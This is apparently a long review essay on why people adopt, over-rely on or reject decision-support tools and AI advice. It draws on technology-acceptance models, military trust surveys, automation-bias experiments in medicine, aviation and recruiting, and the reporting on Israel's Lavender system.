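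By 2003 there were at least eight competing models of why people adopt new technology. *User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues, 2003) compared them using data from four organisations and found that they explained between 17% and 53% of the variation in people's intentions to use a technology. The paper then combined the models into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT), which has four main factors.

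| Factor | What the person believes | Where it had an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | The system will help me do my job | On intention, most strongly among younger men |
| Effort expectancy | The system is easy to use | On intention, mainly soon after training |
| Social influence | People who matter to me think I should use it | On intention, mainly where use was compulsory and the system was new to people |
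| Facilitating conditions | I have the equipment, knowledge and help I need | On use itself, mostly among older workers with more experience of the system |

Venkatesh and colleagues reported that UTAUT explained 69% of the variation in intention to use a tool, which people often quote as about 70%. They got this figure by pooling three rounds of answers from the same 215 employees and adding many interactions between the model's four factors and age, gender, experience and whether use was voluntary. Without the interactions, the pooled figure was 27%. In any single round, the full model explained about 45%. For actual use, the pooled figures were 37% without interactions and 47% with them. The 47% is a respectable result for a questionnaire, but it leaves more than half of the variation in use unexplained.

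Researchers in this tradition are commonly criticized because they often ask people how much they use a system instead of measuring it. Someone who has just called a program useful may report using it more to sound consistent. In Davis's second study, participants predicted their own future use, and the correlation with usefulness rose to 0.85. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* addressed this problem by measuring people's actual use of an email system. Cause and effect can also run the other way, because people who use a program every day may come to find it useful.

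Questionnaires about whether users think a decision-support tool makes their work faster, easier or better can miss its effect on the quality of their decisions. A radiologist could honestly answer yes about software that saves her an hour a day but makes her miss more tumours. Researchers also use the models to explain why people use a tool and, usually, to find ways to increase its use. They do not distinguish people who sensibly leave a bad tool unused from people who resist change.

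### Habit, losses and first impressions

Status quo bias is a preference for the current arrangement simply because it is the current one. An operator with this bias holds a new aid to a standard of proof that she never applies to her old routine. One test is to reverse the starting point. If a hospital would not pay to install a tool, and an identical hospital that already had the tool would not give it up for the same money, at least one of them is probably favouring whatever it has. Reluctance alone is poor evidence of bias, because people have to learn a new tool while their other work continues, and they may have to answer for its mistakes.

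Armed forces may be especially slow to change. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, notes that military norms favour caution about new technology, particularly when it threatens existing cultures and missions. A report on generative AI in the US military by the Mack Institute, a research centre at the Wharton business school, also predicts inertia and aversion to change. To encourage people to adopt the tools rather than order them to, it recommends involving them in development and demonstrating the product before formal training starts.

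Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. In the earlier example, the aid is right in 90 of 100 cases and the operator in 80, and their mistakes are independent. If she always followed the aid, it would correct 18 of her errors and introduce 8 new ones. She would get 10 more cases right, but if she minds each new error more than 2.25 times as much as she values each correction, she will prefer to work alone. The new errors are also unusually painful, because each time she had the right answer and gave it up.

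Operators may stop using a good tool because of a bad first impression, even when they aren't being irrational. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time and 100 operators each try it on five cases. About 59 will see no mistakes, and about 8 will see two or more. For those 8, the aid was right in at most 60% of cases, and some will stop using it. They won't see the later cases that would have changed their minds. The 59 will keep using the aid and find out that it makes mistakes. Bad luck at the start therefore tends to have a longer effect than good luck. Lushenko cites research in which people's high initial trust in AI declined as they met its errors, which fits what happens to the 59.

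### Peers, commanders and managers

People also decide whether to use a tool by watching what others do with it. Copying colleagues is sensible if they have tested the tool, but if most of them were copying too, a whole unit's habits may stem from what happened to one or two people in the first week.

Lushenko suspects that some people in armed forces feign trust in AI, because leaders set the culture and subordinates know what they are expected to think. This is consistent with the UTAUT results. Venkatesh and colleagues found that social influence had no significant effect where use was voluntary, and that where use was compulsory its effect faded as people gained experience. They attribute this pattern to compliance with those who can reward or punish. A commander's enthusiasm can therefore increase recorded use without changing anyone's opinion of the tool. Some operators will open the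 tool and ignore its advice. Others may take an order to use it as an order to agree with it, which is more dangerous. Acceptance models can't distinguish the two responses because they don't cover what people do with the advice once they use the tool.

The people who choose the technology also come under pressure. In *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023) give the example of the Boeing 737 Max. Boeing was trying to stay ahead of its competitors and had moved the engines to save fuel, which changed how the aircraft flew. It added software that made the new model handle like the old one, so that it could sell the aircraft as an update and avoid expensive retraining of pilots. In two crashes a few months apart, a sensor gave wrong readings and the software put the aircraft into repeated dives, killing everyone on board. The software controlled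 the aircraft rather than supporting decisions, and the pilots had no say in its adoption. Christianson and colleagues conclude that armed forces should introduce AI gradually, in training first, so that operators learn its faults before they depend on it.

### What makes officers trust a military AI

Lushenko's own experiment tested which features of a military AI make senior officers trust it. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the armed forces will draw their generals and admirals. In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, he reports that nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 ratings in total.

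In Lushenko's conjoint design, each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a war against an equally strong enemy. Nine features of the technology varied at random, so he could estimate how much each one mattered on average. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which he converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change in the description | Average change in trust |
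|---|---|
| Most civilian casualties instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Highest accuracy instead of lowest | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Gathering intelligence instead of carrying out strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

Trust did not clearly depend on whether the technology was on the ground, in the air or in space, or on which other countries had it. It was also about the same under US regulation as under international regulation. Even at the lowest level of accuracy, the officers' average rating was 0.59, slightly on the trusting side of the midpoint, although Lushenko emphasises their scepticism.

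The large effect of civilian casualties is weak evidence about adoption, because the officers had read the technology's results before judging it, whereas a commander deciding whether to use a new tool doesn't yet know how many people it will harm. The paper also presents its findings as evidence about strategic decisions, such as those leaders make in a crisis, although its scenario described a technology used in battle. Lushenko argues that officers probably apply similar standards at both levels, but he did not test this. He also defines trust as a decision to use a technology but measured it with a rating.

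In November 2023 he gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at universities. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept lower accuracy, especially when the technology contributed most to the mission. If this is a difference between generations, US forces will become more receptive to AI as the cadets are promoted. If it comes from age or inexperience, the cadets may be as wary as the senior officers by the time they hold command. Konaev and colleagues pointed out the same ambiguity in an earlier survey of the general public. Resolving it requires surveying the same people repeatedly.

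### The trust paradox

Many people use technology they say they distrust. Christianson and colleagues mention a Pew survey in which 82% of Americans were at least as wary of AI as excited about it, at a time when more people than ever were using it.

In *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”*, Kreps, George and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the gap between people's support for uses of AI and their trust in them. In October 2022 they asked 1,008 US citizens about hypothetical uses of AI in cars, armed drones, surgery, police surveillance and social media moderation. Respondents rated their support for each use and, separately, their trust in it. Support was higher than trust in all five areas, by between 0.045 (social media) and 0.059 (police surveillance) on a scale from 0 to 1.

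Support exceeded trust by only about a fifth of a point on the original five-point scale, so "paradox" is a strong word for this result. A gap that size would appear if one person in five rated support a point higher than trust and everyone else rated the two equally. It does not show that most people support systems they distrust. Accuracy made a larger difference, with both support and trust nearly 0.4 of a point higher when the AI was right 99% of the time instead of 85%.

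A second experiment examined the reasons for these attitudes. Four beliefs helped to explain how people responded to different kinds of AI: a fear of missing out, a judgement that the benefits outweigh the risks, a view of AI as an efficient substitute for people, and confidence that safeguards will improve. Transparency made no significant difference. But the four beliefs were about as closely connected with trust as with support, so they don't explain why support is higher than trust. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment did not study this gap directly.

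Supporting police surveillance is also very different from operating it. An operator may use a tool she doesn't fully trust because her employer requires it or because she can check its output. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, calls the same gap among officers a serious problem. That is true if the people who have to use the technology can't check it. If they can, using a tool while doubting it may be what calibrated reliance requires.

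### Pilots and usage figures

Organisations often try out a tool with volunteers, who tend to be the people who already like it. Suppose 30 of a hospital's 100 radiologists join a pilot and accept the tool's answer in 80% of the cases where they disagree with it, while the other 70 would do so in 40%. The hospital expects 80% reliance based on the pilot, but when it makes the tool compulsory, the rate across all 100 radiologists is 52%.

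The error can also go the other way. Volunteers may know more about AI and be better at spotting its mistakes, while reluctant colleagues who are forced to use the tool may follow it to stay out of trouble. Pilot projects also tend to come with extra help, such as a developer who answers questions the same day, and UTAUT suggests that such support affects use directly. Dropouts can distort the results too. If the 10 least satisfied volunteers leave after a month, average satisfaction goes up although nobody has changed their mind. A hospital can avoid much of this by choosing departments at random from all those that will eventually get the tool, and by continuing to count the people who stop using it.

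News that a whole organisation has adopted a tool is even harder to interpret. Researchers quoted in Defense One (2026) say that the United States, China and Russia are experimenting with AI decision support in their command structures. The reports about Maven show that some US headquarters use it. We cannot tell from these accounts what share of the officers with access open the tool when they have a choice, or how often it changes what they do.

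Usage logs would help, but they count a person who opens a compulsory tool and ignores it as a user. They also miss unofficial use. A doctor who finds the hospital's approved system slow may describe the case to a chatbot on her own phone, and the hospital will record her as someone who doesn't use AI. Davis's account predicts her choice, since the chatbot seems more useful and easier to use. But the hospital has not tested the chatbot or trained her to use it, and if she follows a wrong answer, there may be no record that she received any advice.

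## Why operators accept wrong advice

Anyone who uses a decision-support tool for long enough will accept a few of its mistakes. People usually attribute this to automation bias, a term that covers several different things that can go wrong between seeing the tool's advice and making a decision.

Suppose software labels a mammogram as low risk even though the image shows a small tumour. After months of correct labels, the radiologist may already be thinking about the next patient and only glance at the image. Checking the label would mean finding last year's images and comparing them, which she may decide isn't worth the effort. If she does look closely, the label may still bias her judgement, so that a patch she would otherwise have called suspicious seems only slightly odd. She may even see the patch clearly but dismiss it, assuming that the software has taken it into account. She may also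 feel that some of the responsibility lies with the software or whoever bought it.

A radiologist who accepts wrong advice can miss a tumour for different reasons, and a hospital that only counts missed tumours can't tell which reason applied. The hospital needs to know because extra time for checking won't help a radiologist who looks at the right part of the image without taking it in. Experimenters can separate some of the causes by recording what people looked at before they decided.

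### Looking without noticing

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) provides the most detailed evidence of this kind. In its first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, they had to identify the fault and order the right repair. One group of 14 worked without an aid, and the other three groups had one that diagnosed the fault. Students could check a diagnosis by opening two to four readings, though for the hardest faults they also had to adjust the system and see what happened. They had trained for hours, and the experimenters had explicitly warned them that the aid could be wrong.

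The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one, which 18 of the 42 students who had an aid accepted. Only 1 of the 14 students working alone misdiagnosed the same fault.

Complacency, the term human-factors researchers use for insufficient checking of an automated system, fits only 7 of the 18 students. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, whereas those who missed it spent no longer than they had on earlier faults. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing".

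A second experiment, with 88 students, tested the idea by stopping the simulation as soon as each student had responded to a wrong diagnosis and asking what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. Six had not checked everything. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the diagnosis implied, when it was much too low. Only one student knew that the evidence contradicted the aid and accepted the diagnosis anyway, and he couldn't give a clear reason.

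Manzey and colleagues conclude that the four students had looked at the readings without paying attention. The students may instead have expected the readings to fit the diagnosis, and read or remembered the numbers that way. Four people are too few to show which explanation is right. Under either one, a log showing that an operator opened the relevant evidence is poor proof that she checked it.

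Deliberately discounting contrary evidence was rare in this experiment, perhaps because the readings contradicted the aid so plainly. It may be more common when the evidence is ambiguous or comes in a different form. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots followed wrong advice about ice on their aircraft even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The pilots did worse with wrong advice than with no aid, especially when the aid told them what to do as well as where the ice was. In the capsule experiment, by contrast, students were about equally likely to accept the wrong diagnosis whether the aid only named the fault, also listed the repairs, or carried out the repairs itself once they agreed.

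The second experiment also casts some doubt on the common view that a tool's long record of good performance makes people complacent. Some students saw 5 correct diagnoses before the critical error and others saw 20. Trust rose during the longer run, but students were no more likely to accept the error after it. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones and 3 of 22 after 20, a difference that could easily be chance. But even the longer run lasted only two hours, so the result may not hold for operators who have used a reliable tool for years.

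Seeing the aid fail earlier made a much clearer difference. Only 2 of the 44 students who had received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session accepted the later wrong one, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. The first group's trust in the aid gradually recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking almost everything.

Despite these errors, the aid was still useful. In the first experiment, students with an aid diagnosed nearly all of the 18 earlier faults correctly, compared with about 91% for those working alone. With the wrong diagnosis included, the students with an aid were still right about 98% of the time. Whether the benefits outweigh the errors depends on how often the aid fails and how serious its failures are. In a real capsule, a single wrong repair order could matter more than all the time saved.

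### The effort of checking

Over time, the students with an aid stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, while still opening about 93% of the essential ones. This was a sensible way to save effort. But they skipped more of the necessary steps when checking was harder, completing nearly 98% of them for the simplest faults and 91% for the most complex. The group whose aid carried out repairs itself skipped the most steps on the complex faults, usually steps that required adjusting the system.

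Medical research also suggests that people are more likely to accept wrong advice when it is hard to check. Human-factors researchers had mostly linked automation bias to doing several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the literature in *Automation bias and verification complexity* and found that the bias also occurs when people have only one task, typically a diagnosis that is complicated to verify. A doctor checking a warning about a combination of drugs, for example, may need the patient's kidney results, the dose and a reference book. Lyell and Coiera caution that few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control group.

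Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, measured checking directly in a simulated prescribing task. Fewer participants looked up the relevant drug information when the software gave wrong advice than when they had no software. Participants who spent a smaller share of their time on the drug references also made more errors. The first result is good evidence that the software took the place of checking. The second is harder to interpret, because careful people may check more and also make fewer mistakes for other reasons.

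Even operators who notice a mistake may leave it alone if correcting it is a nuisance. The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed annotations suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra work, and those with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. Making the evidence easier to see won't solve this problem if accepting a suggestion takes one click and rejecting it requires a form.

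Some unwillingness to check advice is reasonable. If a check takes five minutes and the aid is wrong once in a hundred cases, an operator spends more than eight hours, on average, to find each error, even if her checks never fail. Most people would think that worthwhile if the error concerned a tumour and absurd if it were a spelling mistake. However, the operator spends the time checking, while someone else often suffers most of the harm from an error.

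A feeling of shared responsibility could make this worse. If a radiologist expects the hospital or the manufacturer to take part of the blame, she has less to lose by skipping a check. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) raise a similar concern that spreading military decisions across people and machines may erode people's sense of moral agency. This is plausible, but neither the capsule experiments nor the prescribing experiment varied who would answer for a mistake, so they can't show how much shared responsibility matters.

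### How a recommendation pulls an estimate

An operator can check carefully and still be wrong because the recommendation has shifted her judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this kind of anchoring separately from cases where people abandon a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone. Two weeks later they assessed the same images with estimates from a working AI system, which was very accurate on about half of them and made substantial errors on the rest.

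To count cases of automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because one type of genetic test requires that share of tumour cells. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone ended up wrong along with the AI. In 29 others, an expert moved with the AI from wrong to right. Following the AI across the 25% line therefore introduced slightly more mistakes than it corrected, even though the experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12.

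The 7% falls within the 6% to 11% range that Rosbach and colleagues cite from an earlier review of other medical fields, *Automation bias* by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011). But the 560 estimates include cases where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong alone, so the expert could not have abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. The rate among the remaining cases must be higher, and it is more useful for judging how well experts resist bad advice.

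Anchoring can produce the same errors even when the expert doesn't adopt the AI's answer. Suppose the true figure is 18%, an expert would have said 20%, and the AI says 40%. If she settles on 30%, she has judged the AI's estimate too high but still crossed the 25% line. Rosbach and colleagues report what they describe as a moderate anchoring effect. The experts' final estimates depended on their own first estimates with a weight of 0.55 and on the AI's estimates with a weight of 0.44.

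These weights are not strong evidence of bias because, as explained earlier, a weight near 0.5 is right for an equally accurate adviser whose errors are unrelated to one's own. The study also had no group that estimated twice without the AI. An expert's second estimate and the AI's estimate both depend on the image, so they would agree to some extent even if she ignored the AI, and the calculation would count that agreement as influence. Some of the 38 harmful changes may also have been ordinary variation between looks. The experts also moved towards AI estimates that were worse than their own, though less strongly, which is more worrying.

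### Whether written reasons make errors harder to catch

The pathologists also saw an explanation with each AI estimate, consisting of example images and marks on the cells the software had detected. Rosbach and colleagues suspect that these explanations made the pathologists trust the system more, but they can't test this because every AI estimate came with one.

Whether reasons help operators catch wrong advice is a more pressing question for chatbots, which give their reasons in fluent prose. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a doctor that a patient's rash is a reaction to a new medicine, and adds that such rashes often appear within two weeks of the first dose. Because this explanation fits some of the facts, the doctor may stop looking for another. But the reasons also give her something to check. If the patient never took the medicine, she can see at once that the answer is wrong, which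 a diagnosis without reasons would not have revealed.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the reasons contain claims that doctors can check quickly. To find out, researchers would have to give doctors the same wrong recommendation with and without the written reasons. A trial that compares correct chatbot advice with deliberately wrong advice can show how much harm wrong advice does, but not whether fluent writing adds to that harm.

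### Can a more accurate tool make people worse?

A more accurate tool makes fewer mistakes, but operators may catch a smaller share of them. This pattern, sometimes called a paradox, need not make decisions worse overall. Suppose one tool makes 25 errors in 100 cases and its operator catches 10 of them, while a better tool makes 5 errors and its operator catches none. The first operator ends up with 15 wrong decisions and the second with 5. A better tool leads to worse decisions overall only if the loss of vigilance outweighs the reduction in the tool's errors.

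Operators of an accurate tool may become less vigilant partly because they rarely see it fail. In the first 50 cases, nearly every operator will see an error if the aid is right 90% of the time, but about 60% will see none if it is right 99% of the time. The capsule experiment suggests that those 60% would be much easier to mislead, although Manzey and colleagues did not compare aids of different accuracy. A more accurate tool's errors may also be harder to spot, because it gets the easy cases right and fails on those that confuse people too.

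Loft compared aids of different accuracy in the air traffic experiment described earlier, and found signs that people use a very accurate aid differently. The analysis modelled each decision as gathering evidence until there is enough to choose. When the aid was right 75% of the time, participants mostly treated it as an adviser and formed their own view of the aircraft. When it was right 95% of the time, they counted its advice as evidence in itself. Giving a better aid more weight is sensible, but it also means that a wrong recommendation moves the operator further towards a wrong decision.

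Accepting wrong advice can also be a rational way to save effort. Dell’Acqua’s *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a mathematical model in which an operator can either follow a machine or make the effort to find the right answer herself. In a simplified version, suppose she thinks the effort is worthwhile only if the machine has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the machine is right 80% of the time, she checks every case and makes no mistakes. If it is right 95% of the time, she checks nothing and gets 5% of cases wrong. The better machine leads to worse decisions, even though she behaves rationally given the effort checking takes.

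Dell'Acqua keeps the model's mathematics simple by assuming that anyone who makes the effort always finds the right answer, and thinks the basic tension would remain without this assumption. But the assumption matters a great deal in practice. Suppose the machine is right 95% of the time, while the operator is right only 80% of the time even when she tries hard. If she can't tell which of the machine's answers are wrong, she should accept them all.

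Dell'Acqua tested the idea with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications and judged whether the applicant's mathematical ability was above a certain level. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew the applicants' actual scores. He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, practised with feedback on the first 12 applications, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Those with the 75% AI spent more time on each application and followed its advice less often than those with the 85% AI.

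They also made slightly better decisions on average, but this result is much less secure. The difference was statistically significant only on a score that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. On the plain question of whether recruiters made the right choice, it could have been chance. In Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, the author works out the approximate percentages from Dell'Acqua's results:

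| AI assistance | AI's accuracy alone | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 72.3% |
| Less accurate AI | about 75% | 75.4% |
| More accurate AI | about 85% | 74.4% |

If these figures are right, recruiters with the more accurate AI would have raised their accuracy by more than 10 percentage points by always following it. They must therefore have rejected at least 10 correct recommendations in every 100 cases. The experiment is famous for showing that people rely too much on good AI, but these figures suggest that it also involved a great deal of under-reliance, perhaps because inattentive recruiters overruled the AI in the wrong cases.

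Collins also points out that the two groups read different descriptions. The more accurate AI was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other as having performed "well" and made "some". The wording could have affected the recruiters as much as the percentages did. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

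Popular accounts have been less careful. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking". Collins quotes a passage from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* in which recruiters with high-quality AI do worse even than those with no AI, but Dell'Acqua found that both imperfect AIs improved performance on average. It is reasonable to conclude that people put in less effort when they believe a tool is better, but the recruiter experiment is not a good reason to buy a worse tool.

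### Time pressure

Hurried operators may rely more on an aid because they have less time to check it. Rosbach and colleagues tested this by giving the pathologists only ten seconds per image for half of the images. Under the time limit, the weight of the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and a separate measure of reliance also increased. But the pathologists abandoned 19 correct answers for wrong ones both with and without the limit.

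The wrong answers were off by an average of about 28 percentage points when time was short, compared with 19 when it was not. Rosbach and colleagues take this to mean that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. With only 19 cases in each condition and a wide spread in both, the difference could also be due to chance. The experts' unaided estimates were also less accurate when they had to hurry, which could explain the higher weight for the AI. A noisier first estimate would predict the second one less well even if the AI had no additional influence.

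Other research on the effects of time pressure has produced conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people depended more on automation under time pressure and another in which they depended on it less. They also cite an experiment on predicting students' grades in which people with less time adjusted less from the AI's suggestion, and a study of consumer prices in which time pressure did not affect anchoring.

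Part of the conflict may arise because tasks differ in which step hurried people can skip. They will probably accept the advice if checking it takes a long time and accepting it takes one click, but they may ignore the aid to save time if they can judge the case at a glance and would have to read the aid's output. The type of deadline may also matter. Pathologists usually feel rushed because many samples are waiting, not because each one is timed, so a ten-second limit may produce different habits.

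Designers can also build a deadline into the aid. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which the most automated aid went ahead with a repair unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed period. Participants with that aid spent more time checking than those with a less automated one. In Manzey and colleagues' version, the most automated aid waited for the operator's agreement, and the students who used it spent less time checking. The fixed period may have encouraged people to use all the time available, whereas people who can end the task by pressing a button have a reason to press it early.

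### Workload

Workload is the amount a person has to attend to and keep in mind, and it can be high even without a deadline. A radiologist with all afternoon to read one complicated scan may still have to combine a dozen pieces of evidence. Lyell and Coiera found that automation bias seems to be associated with this mental load, whether it comes from several tasks or from one difficult one. This would explain why people accept bad advice even when they have only one diagnosis to make.

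Workload alone can't explain the results of the capsule experiment. All the students also had to record a carbon dioxide reading every minute and click on an icon when it appeared. Those without an aid had to find every fault themselves as well, yet only one of them misdiagnosed the critical fault. The aid's wrong diagnosis must also have contributed. Students without an aid had to think about what the readings meant, while those with one could check the readings without thinking about them and still finish the task.

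This also makes it hard to predict the effect of an aid that reduces workload. Students who had the most automated aid reported the greatest relief and did better on one of their extra jobs. But on the most complex faults they checked the aid less, even though they had spare capacity to check it more thoroughly.

### Lavender and Gospel

The best-known claims that soldiers approve an AI's recommendations without thinking are about the Israeli military in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news outlet, published an investigation of Lavender, a system that reportedly marked people as suspected militants. The investigation relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, one of whom described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. According to the investigation, the military had checked a sample and knew that Lavender was wrong about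 10% of the time. A related system, Gospel, reportedly recommends buildings to strike.

The Israeli military disputed this account. It denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence from different sources. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently, though such a rule doesn't show that analysts followed it. The officers had first-hand knowledge, but they were anonymous and their experience may not have been typical. The military had access to the full record but an obvious interest in defending itself. Nadibaidze and colleagues, whose review covers both systems, note that without privileged access it is difficult to establish what part such a system played in a particular use of force.

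Even if the 20-second figure is accurate and typical, it does not prove automation bias. Choosing a target usually involves several stages, including identifying, tracking, vetting and approving it. An officer could reasonably approve a target in 20 seconds if colleagues had spent hours examining it, but not if nobody else had. The same officers may have approved targets proposed by human analysts just as quickly. In that case the problem would be careless approval in general, and replacing the software with people would not solve it.

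Quick approval might also reflect a policy. If a recommendation has a 90% chance of being correct, the calculation used earlier for the air-defence officer implies that striking has the lower expected loss only if a wrongful strike counts as less than nine times as bad as letting a real militant go. Including the other people the strike might kill weakens the case for striking. If commanders accepted a 10% error rate and told officers to proceed, the officers may have understood that some targets were wrong. The commanders would then be mainly responsible, and training officers to be more sceptical of software would change little.

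To show automation bias, investigators would need cases in which Lavender was wrong and the officer had evidence of the mistake, or could have obtained it in the time allowed. They would also need to know how often officers rejected Lavender's recommendations, and what officers did with similar evidence when no machine had recommended the target. None of this makes a 20-second check acceptable, because even an alert, unbiased officer who confirms only that a target is male can't tell whether the system has wrongly marked him as a militant.

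## Why operators reject correct advice

Recruiters who worked with the more accurate AI in Dell'Acqua's study overruled it often enough to lose most of its advantage, although they are well known for trusting it too much. Inattention alone can't explain why they overruled it, since an operator who had stopped thinking would have accepted all of its advice.

Rejecting correct advice is sometimes sensible. The air-defence officer who held fire at 65% made the right decision on the evidence he had, even if the aircraft turned out to be hostile. But people also reject good advice for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. They may judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's, or be overconfident in their own answers. They may learn to ignore an alarm after repeated false alerts. When lives are at stake, they may prefer advice from a person.

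### Harsher judgement of machine errors

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the term "algorithm aversion" in a paper of that title. In five experiments, participants forecast real outcomes, such as how well business students had done on their course. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, either their own or someone else's. Before choosing, some participants saw how the model's forecasts had turned out, some saw how a person's had, and others saw both or neither.

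The model was more accurate than the people, but participants who had seen its results were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't, even if they had watched it beat the human forecaster. Participants lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

Participants also tended to think that people are better than models at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. There is some sense in this, because software that marks a pacemaker as a tumour will probably do the same with the next pacemaker, whereas a junior doctor would be unlikely to repeat the mistake. One strange error can therefore reveal more about a program than about a person. But those of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants who saw both sets of results had more than one error to judge by, and could see that the model did better overall, whatever its flaws. Nobody can forecast a student's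 career perfectly, so people who abandon any forecaster that errs will end up relying on the one whose errors they forgive most easily, and often that means relying on their own judgment.

An early failure had a much better effect in Manzey and colleagues' space-capsule experiment. Students who had seen the aid fail went on checking almost everything and usually caught its next mistake. They could keep the aid and check it, while Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to choose one forecaster for a whole series. The same loss of confidence can therefore make people check advice carefully in one setting and discard useful advice in another. A radiologist who can compare the software's mark with the image is in the students' position, while a manager who receives a single, unexplained risk score for each job applicant is closer to that of Dietvorst's participants.

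### Too much weight on one's own answer

People usually move towards advice less than they should, a tendency psychologists call egocentric discounting. One likely reason is that they know why they reached their own answer but see only the adviser's conclusion. A doctor who has spent ten minutes on a diagnosis can recall the symptoms that support it, but the software may show only the name of a different diagnosis.

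Operators who don't learn the correct answers may also judge the aid by how often it agrees with them. In the earlier example, the aid is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases and the operator in 80, and their mistakes are independent. They agree in 74 cases, including 2 in which both are wrong. If the operator assumes that her own answers are correct, she will think the aid is right only 74% of the time and therefore less accurate than she is, although it makes half as many mistakes.

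Soldiers who can see a target directly may have even less use for software's advice. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe Australian experiments on decisions to shoot in which AI-generated information made no detectable difference, for better or worse. They suggest that participants were confident enough in what they could see not to need it. This result is a reason to test most researchers' assumption that operators will give such information at least some weight.

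This result isn't proof of under-reliance. If the AI mostly confirmed what participants had already seen, they had little reason to change their decisions. Dobos and colleagues also warn that it would be hasty to expect no effect in battle. A missile crew sees a symbol on a display rather than an aircraft, so they have no direct view to be confident in.

### Better aids, larger losses

People also seem slow to rely more on an aid when it deserves it. The 127 participants in *Leaving money on the table* fell furthest short of an ideal user when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The researchers, who gave different participants different aids and tasks, had predicted both results. They describe the loss of accuracy as substantial and attribute it to participants not increasing their reliance enough.

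A fixed habit would be enough to produce this pattern. Suppose an operator sides with the aid in half of their disagreements, more or less at random, however good the aid is. Her accuracy with the aid will then be halfway between the aid's accuracy and her accuracy alone. If she is right 80% of the time alone, an aid that is right 85% of the time brings her to 82.5%, 2.5 points less than if she always followed it. An aid that is right 95% of the time brings her to 87.5%, 7.5 points less than if she always followed it. On a harder task, where she is right only 60% of the time alone and the aid is still right 95% of the time, she reaches 77.5%, and the difference grows to 17.5 points.

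Her decisions still improve when she gets a better aid, even though she uses it less efficiently. But a hospital that replaced the 85% aid with the 95% one would get only half of the improvement it paid for.

Operators who judge an aid by its agreement with themselves would have trouble noticing that it had improved at all. With independent mistakes on yes-or-no cases, two aids would seem to them to have the following accuracy:

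| Aid's actual accuracy | Apparent accuracy to an operator who is right 80% of the time | Apparent accuracy to an operator who is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 65% | 55% |
| 95% | 77% | 59% |

An improvement of 20 points looks like 12 to the better operator and 4 to the weaker one. The operators who most need the aid are therefore the least able to see how good it is. This may help to explain both results of the experiment, but it would not apply to people who get prompt feedback.

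The finding is compatible with Loft's air traffic experiment, in which people gave more weight to a more accurate aid, because people can increase their reliance on a better aid but by too little.

### False alarms

In the air-defence example, 95 of the aid's 140 alerts were false. About one officer in seven would get five false alerts in a row at the start, and might then stop looking up when the next one came. Researchers call this tendency to ignore alerts after repeated false alarms the cry-wolf effect.

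Operators are partly right to discount weak alerts, which deserve less of a response than strong ones, but they are wrong to treat them as worthless. In this example, an alert justifies a closer look but not firing, and an officer who has started ignoring alerts loses the aid's warning of 45 of the 50 hostile aircraft.

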